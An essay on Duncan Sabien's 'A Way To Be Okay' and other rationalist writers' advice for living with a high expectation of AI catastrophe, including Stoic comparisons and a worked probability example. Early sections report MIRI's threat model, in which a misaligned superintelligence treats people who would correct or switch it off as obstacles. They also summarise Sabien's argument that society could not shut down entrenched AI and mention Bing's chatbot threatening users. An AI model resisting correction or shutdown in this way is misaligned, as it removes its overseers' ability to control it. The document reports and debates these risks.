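# Duncan Sabien's "A Way To Be Okay": staying well while expecting an AI catastrophe

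## What prompted the essay, and who wrote it?

Duncan Sabien, a writer and teacher, posted the essay "A Way To Be Okay" on the web forum LessWrong on 19 February 2023. He wrote it for people who expect artificial intelligence to kill everyone, probably within their lifetimes, and who still have to live their daily lives. Very roughly, he advises them to judge themselves by whether they did their best, not by whether the world survives.

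LessWrong is the main meeting place of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who want to reason more accurately and who put numbers on their beliefs. The community got much of its vocabulary from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, and it also picked up his fear of advanced AI. Members use "doom" to mean human extinction, or a comparable catastrophe, caused by AI, and a person's "P(doom)" is the probability they give to it. Sabien writes for readers whose P(doom) is already high.

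### The belief behind it

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff have spent two decades on the question and set out their case in *The Problem*. AI companies openly aim to build systems that can do anything a human can, and MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop there. A system that can complete long, difficult projects has to keep steering toward its target when obstacles come up, much as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. Developers train a network until it behaves well rather than writing its target by hand, and they cannot yet tell from inspecting the network what it will pursue once circumstances change. If a system far cleverer than people ends up with the wrong target, anyone who might switch it off or correct it is an obstacle to that target. Getting the target right is called the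 alignment problem. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene soon.

Many AI researchers reject that conclusion, and the argument has unresolved gaps. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) reviewed the book-length version that Yudkowsky wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Kraus asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would beat eight billion people, and what governments and companies would do in the years before one existed. MIRI compares AI training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures who crave ice cream. Unlike evolution, AI developers can pause the process, test the results and make changes. They may also be able to use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones.

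Even the people most alarmed about AI disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has at different times put the risk at 10% within twenty years and at more than 50%. Yudkowsky told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, a confidence that Kraus calls premature. Estimates that differ this much are personal judgements, and so is the premise of Sabien's essay.

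### April 2022

Yudkowsky was already pessimistic before 2022. In late 2021 he called the situation "incredibly grim", a remark that MIRI repeated in its 2024 strategy update. An ambitious research push at MIRI in 2020 and 2021 had also just come to essentially nothing, as Sabien later recalled in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Then, in the spring of 2022, Yudkowsky expressed his pessimism to the whole community at once, in a form that people could not easily ignore.

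On 1 April he posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard to, and that survival was "unattainable". He suggested that people who had been trying to save the world pursue a goal they could still achieve, which was to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. For example, it would be more dignified for a company's managers to hear a clear warning from their own researchers and press ahead anyway than for nobody to have looked for the danger at all. The title was a joke, as was a closing exchange in which an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's prank and is reassured that it is. His pessimism was sincere, however, and Kraus finds it unchanged since.

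Yudkowsky gave dignity a unit. He measured it in humanity's log odds of survival. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log odds = log₂( p / (1 − p) )

A 1% chance of survival is odds of 1 to 99, and a 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49, about twice as good. On this scale, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or "bit", of dignity. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and doubling those gives 2 to 1, a chance of about 67%. So a rise from 1% to 2% adds about as much dignity as a rise from 50% to 67%, even though it is only one percentage point rather than seventeen.

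Measuring progress in log odds appeals to a pessimist because probabilities near zero barely move. Years of good work might raise the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02%. Most people would round both figures to zero, so it is hard to feel motivated by the change. In log odds, the same work gains a full bit. Whatever raises the log odds also raises the probability, so for someone with a single fixed estimate, the switch changes how the effort feels but not what they decide.

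It can change decisions for someone who is unsure how bad things are. Suppose a person thinks the true chance of survival is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, and must choose between two projects. The first would help only if the chance is 1%, raising it to 2%. The second would help only if the chance is 50%, raising it to 67%. Both projects raise the average log odds of survival by about the same amount, but the second raises the average chance of survival about seventeen times as much. Dignity can therefore mislead as a guide to where effort should go, and it works better as a way to stay motivated.

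Yudkowsky measured dignity by how much people improve humanity's log odds of survival, so giving up earns none. He also rejected lying to keep other people calm, and adopting a hopeless plan on the grounds that everybody is dead anyway if it fails. Many readers still thought he was advising resignation. Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, was willing to assume that doom was very likely and that people should maximise the log odds, but still found the framing "demotivating and depressing".

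Within two weeks, the forum was so busy with all this that Bloom (2022) wrote *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* to slow people down. Bloom, who posts as Ruby, blamed the alarm on Yudkowsky's post coinciding with a run of highly impressive new results from AI laboratories. Readers were calling for fire alarms and deciding on the spot to go into alignment research. Bloom told them to work out their own expectations before reacting to anybody else's, and to be gentle with themselves, since coming to terms with the situation might take months. Bloom thought each person would have to find their own way to live with a high P(doom), so long as it kept them in touch with reality.

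The rest of the guide advised readers not to do anything stupid. Even the people who expected powerful AI soonest thought it was years away, so nobody needed to upend their life that week, and some readers might have nothing useful to contribute yet. Bloom also warned of the "unilateralist's curse." When many people can each take a risky step alone, the person who most overestimates its value is likely to take it, and everyone lives with the result. In a footnote, Bloom leaned toward Yudkowsky's view but told readers that there was no consensus on P(doom).

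The replies show the mood better than the guide does. One reader, who had long followed the subject but had no technical training, understood the forum's majority to be telling them that they were going to die and should quit their job and borrow money for a machine learning degree. The reader could not check whether the majority was right. Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky was a pessimistic outlier even among researchers close to the community, and that he had a record of being more confident than accurate. Someone else wondered whether the forum would look back in twenty years and be amazed that it had joined the many groups that had expected the end of the world.

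In the same month, Chris Scammell and DivineMango (2022) compiled *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*. So many people had posted emotional strategies for facing doom after "Death With Dignity" that they thought a directory would help, and they asked readers to send in more. They recommended starting with Bloom's guide and told anyone in a mental health crisis to see a professional. In the introduction to their updated edition, they describe the ideal as a kind of wellbeing that would hold even if the chance of solving alignment fell to zero. Sabien set out to meet a similar, demanding standard.

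### Duncan Sabien

Sabien came to the subject as a teacher of thinking skills. In *Center for Applied Rationality Workshop (2018)*, he introduced himself to a conference audience as the curriculum director and chief operating officer of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit. CFAR ran workshops of four and a half days in which participants practised techniques for making decisions and noticing their own mistakes. Sabien wrote its handbook in 2016. In its introduction to the *CFAR Handbook*, CFAR called him a former employee and gave him most of the credit for turning a stack of worksheets and notes into something readable.

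Sabien's most relevant earlier essay is *Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options* (2021), in which he gave the name "fabricated option" to a choice that seems available but never was. His examples range from bans on price gouging to a parent who imagines forcing a child to keep playing the piano without harming their relationship. He uses the idea again in "A Way To Be Okay".

In forum comments from 2025, Sabien wrote that he worked for MIRI, that the case for doom had persuaded him in 2015, and that it had on the whole grown stronger since. He said that he did not understand everything Yudkowsky understands and could not speak for him. He described expert opinion as "fairly split", but he saw a split over whether a technology will kill everyone as itself a reason for alarm.

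He also wrote *Takeover Not Required* (2025) for a MIRI essay series in which writers give their own views, not the institute's. He predicts that people will willingly hand AI systems control of power grids and finance because the systems work, and will then find them too disruptive to remove. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes as a tribute, but settled for a voluntary dimming of the lights after an outcry. Sabien doubts that a world that could not manage a two-minute shutdown would switch off its AI in a crisis, and concludes that "We can just shut it down" is a fabricated option.

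So Sabien shares the belief he helps others live with, and he was writing about his own situation as well as his readers'. This doesn't give him special authority on whether the belief is true.

### February 2023 and after

Sabien posted the essay in the month that Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to the public. The chatbot, also known as Sydney, berated and threatened some users, and MIRI still cites it as a case where the public could see how messy an AI was beneath its polished surface. That month, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger published a LessWrong post titled "Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned". Bing need not have prompted Sabien's essay, since people had already wanted such advice for ten months, but it ensured that he had worried readers.

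Scammell and DivineMango report that Sabien and Gretta Duleba wrote their essays "collaboratively and in parallel". Duleba's, titled "Another Way To Be Okay", focuses more on presence and acceptance. She later took charge of communications at MIRI, as she explained in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team*. Scammell and DivineMango added both essays to the April 2023 edition of their list, where they called Sabien's central idea "Stoic-flavored" and quoted it at length.

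LessWrong's users as a whole were less enthusiastic. Each year they nominate posts from an earlier year that they think have lasted, then review them and vote. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports that users wrote 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662, and that 408 people voted. "A Way To Be Okay" came 211th of the 214 posts in the published ranking. Only 209 posts had both a review and a positive vote total, so Sabien's essay may well have had a total of zero or below. Duleba's essay is not in the ranking.

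Sabien's essay did poorly in the community's own vote on lasting value, though reaching the final ranking put it ahead of some 96% of the year's posts. Voters had nothing against the author, since two of Sabien's other posts came fourth and tenth, or against the genre, since an essay urging alignment researchers not to give up playful thinking came seventh. The vote doesn't measure whether the essay steadied the people who needed it in 2023, who may have read it once and moved on.

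### Where the premise stands

Sabien's readers believed that doom was likely and near. MIRI wrote in 2025 that it would be uncomfortable ruling out the arrival of AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. This forecast is about capability, and a very capable system would not necessarily kill people. Kraus judged in December 2025 that nobody yet knew how hard alignment would be or whether a misaligned system could seize power. He thought it just as premature for sceptics to declare victory, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

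## How does the essay argue that one can be okay, and does the argument hold?

Sabien's argument has five premises, none of them about AI, and it would apply just as well to someone with a terminal illness.

Sabien starts with the seemingly obvious claim that nobody fails by not taking a step that was impossible. But people who feel guilty about a catastrophe may be comparing what they did with something they could never have done. Sabien calls such an impossible alternative a fabricated option, and it is hard to recognize when you are the one imagining it. In his earlier essay on the idea, he says he can easily imagine a world exactly like this one except that gyroscopes do nothing strange. A physicist would see that such a world contradicts itself, but Sabien feels no contradiction when he pictures it. He also describes a friend, "Taylor", who has spent years trying to help a partner with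 serious mental health problems. Taylor thinks the choice is between saving the partner and watching them drown, but Sabien suspects it is between letting them drown and drowning with them. Comparing the real options with an impossible rescue makes the best of them look worse than it is.

Sabien then turns to the victory condition, his term for whatever has to happen before a person lets themselves feel that they have succeeded or are okay. He argues that people can choose their victory condition, and that it shouldn't depend on anything outside their control. A job applicant, for example, could count preparing properly as success, rather than getting the job, which depends on the employer.

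Sabien then turns to identity, comparing a person to both a sculpture and its sculptor. The sculpture is the person as they are now, with their health, career and prospects. The sculptor is the set of values that guides how they develop. Someone who loses a career loses part of the sculpture but keeps the values by which they would build another career, and Sabien thinks they can locate their identity in those values. Death ends both the sculpture and the sculptor, so this can only protect a person while they are alive and waiting for the catastrophe.

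He also argues that good years count even if their gains are later lost. His example is girls' schooling in Afghanistan before 2021, when the Taliban retook the country and shut most girls out of secondary school. The years in class still happened, and they were good for the girls. I accept this for what the girls enjoyed or understood at the time, but schooling is also preparation for adult life, and the Taliban did destroy much of that value. Similarly, an AI catastrophe would defeat the purpose of saving for a pension, but it would not erase the value of a happy year with one's children.

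Finally, Sabien draws on a model of psychology in which people are okay only if they have a plan they expect to succeed. His other premises show only that people may change their victory condition. This model implies that anyone who expects doom must change it to be okay, because they don't expect any plan to prevent doom to work. But it is only one model, and plenty of people seem to be okay without much of a plan.

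Sabien concludes that his readers should identify as "the sort of person who does the best they can". Their victory condition should be "I did the best that I could throughout", given what they had and where they were.

Sabien doesn't promise that this will feel good. In the passage that Scammell and DivineMango quote, the end of the species is still "really quite large and really quite traumatic", although it "can't quite cut at the core of you". A person who is okay in this sense still grieves, wants to live and works to prevent the catastrophe. Sabien also thinks that despair would make people less useful. Someone who can be okay only if the world survives, and who is sure it won't, may well stop working and so lose whatever small chance their work offered.

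### One project, two victory conditions

Suppose a researcher thinks a project has a 5% chance of averting catastrophe, and that they have a 90% chance of doing it as well as they can. For simplicity, suppose also that the project can work only if they do their best. Then there is a 5% chance that they do their best and avert the catastrophe, an 85% chance that they do their best and it happens anyway, and a 10% chance that they fall short and it happens.

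If the researcher's victory condition is averting the catastrophe, they expect to fail 95% of the time, and on Sabien's model of psychology they can't be okay. If it is doing their best, they expect to meet it 90% of the time. Changing the condition doesn't change the world's prospects, only how the researcher would judge themselves in the 85% of cases where they do good work and it isn't enough.

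The researcher might then be offered an easier project, with a 2% chance of averting catastrophe and a 99% chance of being done as well as they can. If they only wanted to meet their victory condition, they would switch, lowering humanity's chances by three percentage points. Sabien can answer that someone who picks a worse project for the sake of their own record isn't doing their best. I think that works, but only if "best" is defined as best for preventing the catastrophe.

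A lot also depends on how high a standard the researcher sets. Say they decide that their best is 80 hours a week, and they have a 90% chance of managing it in any given week, however the other weeks went. Sabien's wording includes "throughout", so every week counts. Their chance of managing all 52 weeks of a year is 0.9⁵², or about 0.4%. That is less than a tenth of the project's 5% chance of averting the catastrophe, even though the standard was supposed to be the part they controlled. Their real chance would be even lower because exhaustion builds up, and the project's chance would also fall as their work got worse.

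Sabien's argument holds here because his wording allows for the researcher's limits. A body that needs sleep is part of what the researcher had, and for most people years of 80-hour weeks are a fabricated option. Anna Salamon makes a similar point about AI risk in an essay that Scammell and DivineMango summarise. She thinks AI risk is an emergency in one sense, but that most people would not help by burning out now instead of working at a pace they can keep up.

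### The Stoic archer

Sabien's advice is close to that of the ancient Stoics. Epictetus begins *The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus* by separating what is up to us, such as our opinions and desires, from what is not, such as our bodies, property and reputations. He warns that people who confuse the two will lament and find fault with gods and men. In *How magnanimity is consistent with care*, he asks how anyone can be calm and careful at the same time, and gives the example of people playing dice, who can't know what they will throw but are responsible for using the throw well.

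Sabien's victory condition most closely resembles the Stoic example of an archer. In Cicero's *De Finibus* (1931 translation), a Stoic speaker says that the ultimate end of a man shooting at a mark is to do everything he can to aim straight, and that hitting the mark is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". Sellars, in *Stoicism and the Art of Archery*, traces the comparison to the earlier Stoic Antipater, who held that a good Stoic does all he can to hit the target without making his happiness depend on success.

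But the Stoics went much further than Sabien. Cicero's speaker believes that moral worth is the only good, so a wise person has nothing to grieve over and never feels sorrow or fear. He counts grief as a fault in itself, whatever it leads to. *Of Archery and Virtue* (Klein 2014) applies this view to a doctor. She will do everything in her power to cure her patient, but if she is fully rational she won't desire his recovery, because that would mean holding a false belief about what is good. Sabien's readers, by contrast, are supposed to go on wanting very badly for people to live.

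Klein argues that archery is a poor comparison for Stoic virtue. People practise archery because they want to hit targets, and medicine because they want patients to be healthy. Stoic virtue is more like a game, in which playing well is worth something even though nobody much cares where the ball ends up. The Stoics' ancient critic Carneades objected that every skill, including the skill of living, must aim at something outside itself. Preventing extinction fits Carneades' view better, because there would be little point in doing alignment research well if it didn't matter whether anybody survived.

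This puts Sabien nearer to Aristotle, at least as Klein presents him. Aristotle distinguished a doctor's job, which is to do everything possible for the patient, from the purpose of medicine, which is the patient's health. A doctor whose patient dies may have done her job completely, and she was still right to want him to live. Sabien's position is more human than the Stoics', but it offers less security. The Stoics could promise complete security because they thought nothing outside a person's character was good or bad for that person. Sabien holds that survival matters enormously, so he can promise only that losing it won't affect the core.

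### Is it self-deception?

Sabien recommends Logan Strohl's writing on noticing, but Strohl commented that one version of the essay's approach looked self-deceptive. Strohl didn't elaborate. Bloom, who reported the comment, guessed that Strohl was objecting to people changing their victory condition because they can't meet the old one. The same objection would apply to an archer who misses and then says he only ever cared about his stance.

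The researcher in the example above has at least not deceived themselves about the world, since they still put the project's chance of success at 5%. They could have cheered themselves up by deciding it was 50%, but that would have led to bad decisions.

They might still be wrong about what they want. If they could have a world without the catastrophe, but had to live with knowing that they were lazy throughout, nearly anyone would accept, so survival is still what they care about most. Sabien can agree, because he defined a victory condition as what a person requires before they let themselves feel okay, which need not be what they want most. Bloom defended him along these lines, saying that living in a doomed world changes a person's strategy but not their values. But a reader could mistake "I can live with this" for "I won", and I think the word "victory" makes that mistake easier.

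Sabien partly concedes the point in a postscript, saying that people should be potential "Knights of Infinite Resignation". The phrase comes from *Fear and Trembling* (1843), by the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. In it, a young man loves a princess he can never marry, and sensible people tell him that a rich brewer's widow would be just as good a match. If he is a knight of infinite resignation, he gives up all hope of having the princess but goes on loving her as much as before, and finds a kind of peace in the pain. Kierkegaard ranks him below the knight of faith, who gives her up just as completely and then believes, absurdly, that he will have her after all.

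This answers Strohl better than anything about victory does, since the knight never tells himself that he has won or that he wanted something else. The word "potential" also matters, because Sabien's readers need to be capable of this resignation if it becomes necessary, but someone whose project has a 5% chance of working shouldn't give up hope yet.

### Too easy, or too hard?

Yudkowsky attacked the idea of doing one's best long before he wrote about dignity. *Trying to Try* (2008) ends with "Don't try your best. Win, or fail. There is no best." He argued there that people who only set out to try will accept any plan that looks like trying, instead of looking for one that would win. His example is someone who tries to make a million dollars by buying a lottery ticket with the one dollar they have left after lunch. They have spent all the money they were prepared to call available, so they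 can tell themselves they did their best. Yudkowsky would rather they asked what needs to be done, even if it would cost three times their life savings.

That is nearly the opposite of Sabien's advice. Some readers objected at the time. One, who had failed to become a historian and then succeeded in mathematics, thought it would have been stupid to give up sleep for history. But it is much harder to say when someone should give up on preventing extinction than on becoming a historian, so this objection doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky.

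A better reply is to separate what the researcher aims for from how they judge themselves, as Aristotle did for the doctor. The researcher asks what would avert the catastrophe while working, and asks whether they did their best only when judging themselves. I'm not sure people can keep the two questions apart so neatly. On Sabien's own model of psychology, a person is okay because they expect their plan to meet the victory condition, so they already have that condition in mind when they decide whether the plan is good enough. Yudkowsky expects them to settle for too little at that point.

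Caring too much about the result can also do damage. Sellars retells a memoir by Eugen Herrigel, who studied archery under a Japanese master and found that the harder he tried to hit the target, the more he missed. His master told him to stop caring where the arrow went. But this is one man's account of a physical skill, and a researcher is more likely to go wrong by choosing a bad project than through physical tension. Yudkowsky has no measurements to support his view either.

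Nate Soares seems to disagree with Sabien even more flatly. In a speech to a winter solstice gathering, *How We Will Be Measured (abridged)* (2019), he told his audience that they would get no extra points for persuasive reasons why they couldn't have done more. They would be measured "only by what actually happens". Yet Soares was trying to relieve guilt too. In a related passage that Scammell and DivineMango quote, he says that once people have learned from the past, they have no reason to torment themselves and need only choose the best action available now. He judges how history turns out without judging the person. That avoids Yudkowsky's trap, and it may suit anyone who can stop grading themselves. But a reader who expects doom and can't stop would hear only that they are going to fail.

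*Replacing guilt* (Soares, posting as So8res, 2015) describes people who feel guilty whenever they stop working before they collapse from exhaustion. They may find Sabien's standard too hard. If told to do their best, they will always find another hour they could have worked, and nobody can rerun the year to check. Sabien's allowance for "what I had" rules out blaming oneself for things that became clear only later, but the person still has to decide which options were real at the time. A guilty person will count too many. Sabien saw the opposite risk, that a complacent person will call every inconvenient option fabricated. He warned readers not to take the idea as a reason for helplessness, since there are often third paths, and told them to treat the label "fabricated" as a hypothesis to check.

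His two formulas also give different results after a lapse. Someone who wastes a month has already failed to do their best "throughout", but they can still be the sort of person who tries to do better next month. I would rely more on the second formula, because almost nobody could meet the first for a lifetime. It would also help to settle on a workload in advance and ask a colleague whether it is reasonable, so that the person isn't deciding how much to do when they feel guilty or tired.

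The argument doesn't work for everyone. One reader left the same comment under Sabien's essay and Duleba's *Another Way to Be Okay*, saying that they thought a version of the thesis was true and that people could only become okay through practice, but "I am still not okay". They envied their wife, who as far as they knew had never heard of any of this. They resented AI researchers and "certain MIRI founders", and they planned to leave the forum for good. Somebody replied kindly that they should do whatever they needed to, and hoped they had someone to talk to who already knew about the danger. Another reader of both essays got more out of them, and listed a victory condition within one's own influence as a way to keep doing things rather than be paralysed by depression.

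The unhappy reader hadn't found a mistake in the argument. People can accept every step of it and feel no different, just as a nervous passenger can know that flying is safe and still be afraid. I also suspect that Sabien's advice works better for people with something to do. This reader was apparently not going to work on alignment, so doing their best there might mean doing very little, and meeting such an easy condition would bring them no relief. Their best would have to include the rest of their life, including whether to tell their wife.

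## How do others in the community answer the same question?

Sabien changes the standard by which frightened people judge themselves, rather than trying to remove their fear of doom. Other writers on the same forums have told them to handle the fear differently, keep trying to win, decide how they will behave, or ask whether so much alarm makes sense.

### Treat the feeling differently

Gretta Duleba was helping people with relationship and sex problems when she wrote *Another Way to Be Okay*. She separates troubles people can control from those they can't. Even a leading AI researcher won't save everyone alone, so the catastrophe is mostly outside nearly everybody's control. She recommends grieving, because people who can't accept this make themselves anxious by trying to stay in control, or become angry or depressed.

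Duleba describes how she grieves for a future, because advice on grief usually concerns someone who has died. She pictures in detail the life she had expected and what she loved about it, then reminds herself that it was only a prediction. She then pictures the world she now expects, where most of the differences are bad but a few may be a relief. She lets the feelings build and subside. Afterwards she stretches, drinks some water, rests and gets on with her life, though a large loss takes many rounds of this.

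Duleba's reminder that the future was only a prediction serves much the same purpose as Sabien's fabricated option, since both stop people from comparing their lives with something they never had. But Duleba sets no standard of effort. Sabien requires readers to do their best, while Duleba lets them work on something unrelated to AI and enjoy the good hours as they come. Her approach is easier on someone who has little to contribute, but less useful to someone who will judge themselves anyway and needs a fairer way to do it.

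Johannes Mayer argued in 2023 that Sabien and Yudkowsky had both missed something basic. He read them as redefining success to mean getting as far as possible toward a good outcome. He saw some value in that, but pointed out that people enjoy survival games even though the enemies get stronger until the player inevitably dies. He thought people suffer over the doom because they want it to go away and grasp at hope. When he stopped doing both, he felt at peace, and he still meant to work against the catastrophe because his reasons for doing so hadn't changed.

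If Mayer is right, nobody needs a new victory condition. He would also be a counterexample to the psychological model in Sabien's essay, since he was okay without any plan he expected to succeed. But he had felt this way for one day and said it might be a fluke. He admitted he hadn't explained how he did it, beyond crediting meditation and telling readers to "give up the struggle". He also doubted that people would enjoy these games less if they could play only once, which is hard to believe when the players include one's children.

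The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that both calm and fury can be healthy for people working on these risks. His anger at those who impose the risk on everyone else made him want to band together with people who felt the same, rather than suffer alone. He thought anger might also be more useful than calm, because moral stigma could slow a dangerous technology, and ordinary people who hear someone calmly predict extinction may conclude that the speaker doesn't believe it. Miller conceded that outrage makes people tribal, worse at weighing evidence and sometimes violent. Mayer answered that he tends to distrust angry people, and that a crowd of furious recruits who couldn't explain the risk might discredit the cause.

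They may both be right, about different audiences. Miller's only evidence about health was his own experience, and Duleba counts anger among the ways people make themselves ill. Still, anger corrects a problem with Sabien's advice, which is that someone busy grading their own effort can forget that other people are building the thing they fear.

Bloom (2025), in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, accepts the emotion but not the situation that causes it. Bloom had become a parent the year before, and compared the outlook to a terminal illness that everyone has at once. In the comments, Bloom put P(doom) at perhaps 90–95%. The guide advises letting the dread stay, because people can tolerate almost any emotion and fighting it makes it worse. It then advises pursuing whatever is still worth having, just as someone who lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire wouldn't burn the last thousand.

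Bloom also has a rule about which ways of feeling better are legitimate. People may make their beliefs more accurate or change the world, but they may not talk themselves into a falsehood or distract themselves so much that they get worse at dealing with the cause of the bad feeling. Losing oneself in drugs or addictive video games breaks the rule, while keeping a gratitude journal is probably fine because it puts good things alongside the bad.

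It's unclear whether Sabien's method satisfies this rule, because changing a victory condition changes neither the world nor a belief about it. The method does satisfy the rule if the old condition depended on a fabricated option, since recognizing that the option was never available makes a person's beliefs more accurate, but not if they use the new condition as an excuse to stop following the news.

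Bloom refuses to look away from doom and expects to err on the side of looking too much. One commenter thought this resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder, with the person rehearsing the catastrophe in the hope that one more insight will change how they feel. For people who can think of nothing else, Bloom recommends exposure and response prevention, a therapy in which patients face what distresses them without performing their usual rituals. Bloom would expose them to the feelings of doom, but the commenter suggested privately entertaining, for a few minutes, the idea that P(doom) is close to zero. The commenter's exercise seems better for someone who already thinks about doom all day, although a therapist should choose.

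### Keep trying to win

Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy in "Death With Dignity" and objected only to the mindset. He took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind usually has to work out which cards could still save them, called their "outs", and play for those, because limiting the damage won't win the game. In AI safety, this may mean spending most of one's time looking for an out, such as a new alignment strategy, an exceptional researcher or a policy that allows more time. Ladish still hopes to win, though he admits that he probably won't.

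The danger is that people will stake everything on a long shot. Ladish warns against this, but the card game shows how easily it happens. Suppose a player can gamble on a 10% draw followed by an independent 30% chance, which wins 3% of the time, while ordinary play wins 60% of games against a weak hand and none against a strong one. A player who is 90% sure that the opponent's hand is strong will still win 6% of the time with ordinary play, twice as often as with the long shot. They should gamble only if they are more than 95% sure. Estimates of P(doom) vary so much that few people have good grounds for that much confidence about AI.

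Ladish's experience also conflicts with Sabien's model of psychology, because he stays motivated by a goal he doesn't expect to reach. Bloom is sceptical that many people can do this, and recalls Yudkowsky saying that most can't work hard on a plan they feel has less than a 70% chance of success. Bloom suspects that some people who put the chance at 3% treat it as much higher at gut level. Others may have quietly adopted a different goal, to make the best use of whatever chances remain, which is very close to Sabien's victory condition.

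In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner went further than Ladish and rejected dignity as a goal. He imagined someone whose mother is starving inside a professionally locked vault. They aren't a burglar and will probably fail to free her. But Turner thinks they are more likely to find even the dignified plans if they look for a way to get her out than if they look for a dignified attempt. He drew on Yudkowsky's own old warning against merely trying.

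Turner wanted a community that trained researchers, made friends and had fun, partly so that it would be ready if a breakthrough came. He wasn't telling people to work to exhaustion, and he sent readers driven by guilt to Soares's writing about guilt. He also pointed out that feelings aren't beliefs, so a person can feel strong without being optimistic about the future. Bloom broadly agreed but found the tone too much like denial.

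The vault is a good argument about how to search for a plan, but it doesn't help someone who has searched as hard as they could and found none. Bloom was in a similar position when a spouse had cancer. The spouse recovered, but at the time Bloom did many things to avoid later regretting something left undone. Turner's advice and Sabien's are compatible here, as long as the person doesn't start asking Sabien's question while there are still things to try.

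### Decide how to behave

Yudkowsky gave his own answer in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* in December 2025, after journalists and readers had kept asking how he copes. He describes three methods and expects almost nobody to be able to copy them.

His first method comes from writing fiction. A character who goes mad as the world ends is a cliché, and he declines to write himself that way. His second method is to remember that the end of the world isn't about him. As a teenager he had tried to speed up the development of self-improving AI. When he saw that this was a mistake, he reviewed what had gone wrong and changed his policies, but he didn't make his remorse the centre of the story.

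The third method is to decide to stay sane. To explain how that works, he describes a trick he occasionally uses to get out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds and lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he isn't lying to himself about how likely he is to get up. People who keep telling themselves that anyone would fall apart in their position may be making a plan to fall apart, which he refuses to do.

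Sabien and Yudkowsky both ask people to choose what sort of person to be. Sabien then has them check whether they did their best, which Yudkowsky would probably find a little self-absorbed. Yudkowsky's three methods are mainly about conduct, so someone could follow them all, behave impeccably and still be miserable. He says that he has no simple way to switch off suffering itself, and that medication may work better when the problem is brain chemistry.

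One commenter's story suggests that the advice might help only a few people. He had once asked a friend with anorexia, whose original reason for it no longer applied, whether she had considered not being anorexic. Two weeks later she thanked him for helping to cure her, but he expected the same question to be profoundly unhelpful to more than 95% of people in her position. Kaj Sotala was concerned about people whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on a lasting world. They won't know what to do if the world isn't going to last, and deciding not to go crazy doesn't tell them, though Sabien's essay at least gives them something to do.

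### Question the alarm

Valentine, a writer from the same rationalist circles, told readers in late 2022 that their terror about AI really came from an old pain of their own, though he didn't deny the risk. He argued that the body's emergency system exists for dangers that call for action within minutes, so a person whose heart pounds over something years away is responding to that older pain. In his view, thinking about AI distracts people from the pain without healing it, and they come to depend on the distraction as an alcoholic depends on drink. His remedy was to notice thoughts of AI, pause, feel what is happening in the body for a few seconds and carry on. He thought people couldn't usefully help with AI risk until they had got "sober".

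Some readers recognised themselves in Valentine's description, including one who still thought AI might kill everyone. Others said it didn't fit them, and that they feared AI because they didn't want their families to die. Several complained that Valentine had assumed everyone shared his experience. His claim was also hard to test, because he said the addiction caused the wish to hear about the real AI problem.

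One objector imagined being locked in a room, a few days from dying of thirst, with a five-digit code on the door. Trying every combination at one a second would take nearly 28 hours, so survival depends on acting, though not within minutes. Another reader replied that panic wouldn't help there either. That's true, but the fear would still be about the thirst and not about some older pain. Valentine is probably right that panic is a poor state to work in, and wrong that it shows that the fear comes from an older pain. People also don't have to be calm before they can help. One commenter pointed out that people at every stage of coming to terms with their emotions have done good and important work.

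For people whom Valentine's diagnosis fits, Sabien's advice would treat the wrong cause. They could adopt a reasonable victory condition and stay frightened, because the prospect of failing at AI safety did not cause their fear.

Barak (2026), in *You will be OK*, disputes the forecast. Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and teaches computer science at Harvard, thinks AI will most likely improve nearly everyone's life about as much as the changes since pre-industrial times have. After complaints about the title, he added that he couldn't guarantee people would be OK, and that "you will be OK" was also a working hypothesis for daily life. He advises readers to concentrate on the remaining 1 − X if there is a chance X of a catastrophe they can't affect. Americans and Russians got on with their lives during the Cold War, although a nuclear war could have killed them.

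The working hypothesis is close to Sabien's view, since both focus on what a person can control, but Sabien's argument doesn't need the prediction. A commenter who had worked with hospice patients said that those most at peace had usually accepted that they were dying, and thought that telling frightened people it would be fine encouraged denial. Barak answered that the odds of doom were far too low for the comparison. The disagreement therefore depends on P(doom), and a reader at 90% has little reason to be comforted by someone whose estimate is much lower.

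Younger readers complained that they were also afraid of unemployment and of not knowing what to prepare for when the experts disagreed. One noted that Barak had a secure career and a well-paid job at a company building AI. Barak accepted that he was in a comfortable position and had addressed only part of what worries people. His reply to the hospice worker still stands, but it doesn't address these readers' fears.

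### A student of twenty

Mahajan (2025), in *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse*, describes a life much like that of a 20-year-old student who expects a catastrophe within a few years and is deciding whether to finish their degree. Within one semester, he had watched the AI model Claude go from not understanding his homework to solving it easily. Everything felt "both hopeless" and "extremely urgent". He stopped going to lectures, which nobody noticed in a class of 300, and spent most of his time in the research building. A 15-year-old asked in a reply whether it was worth preparing for exams, or going to university at all.

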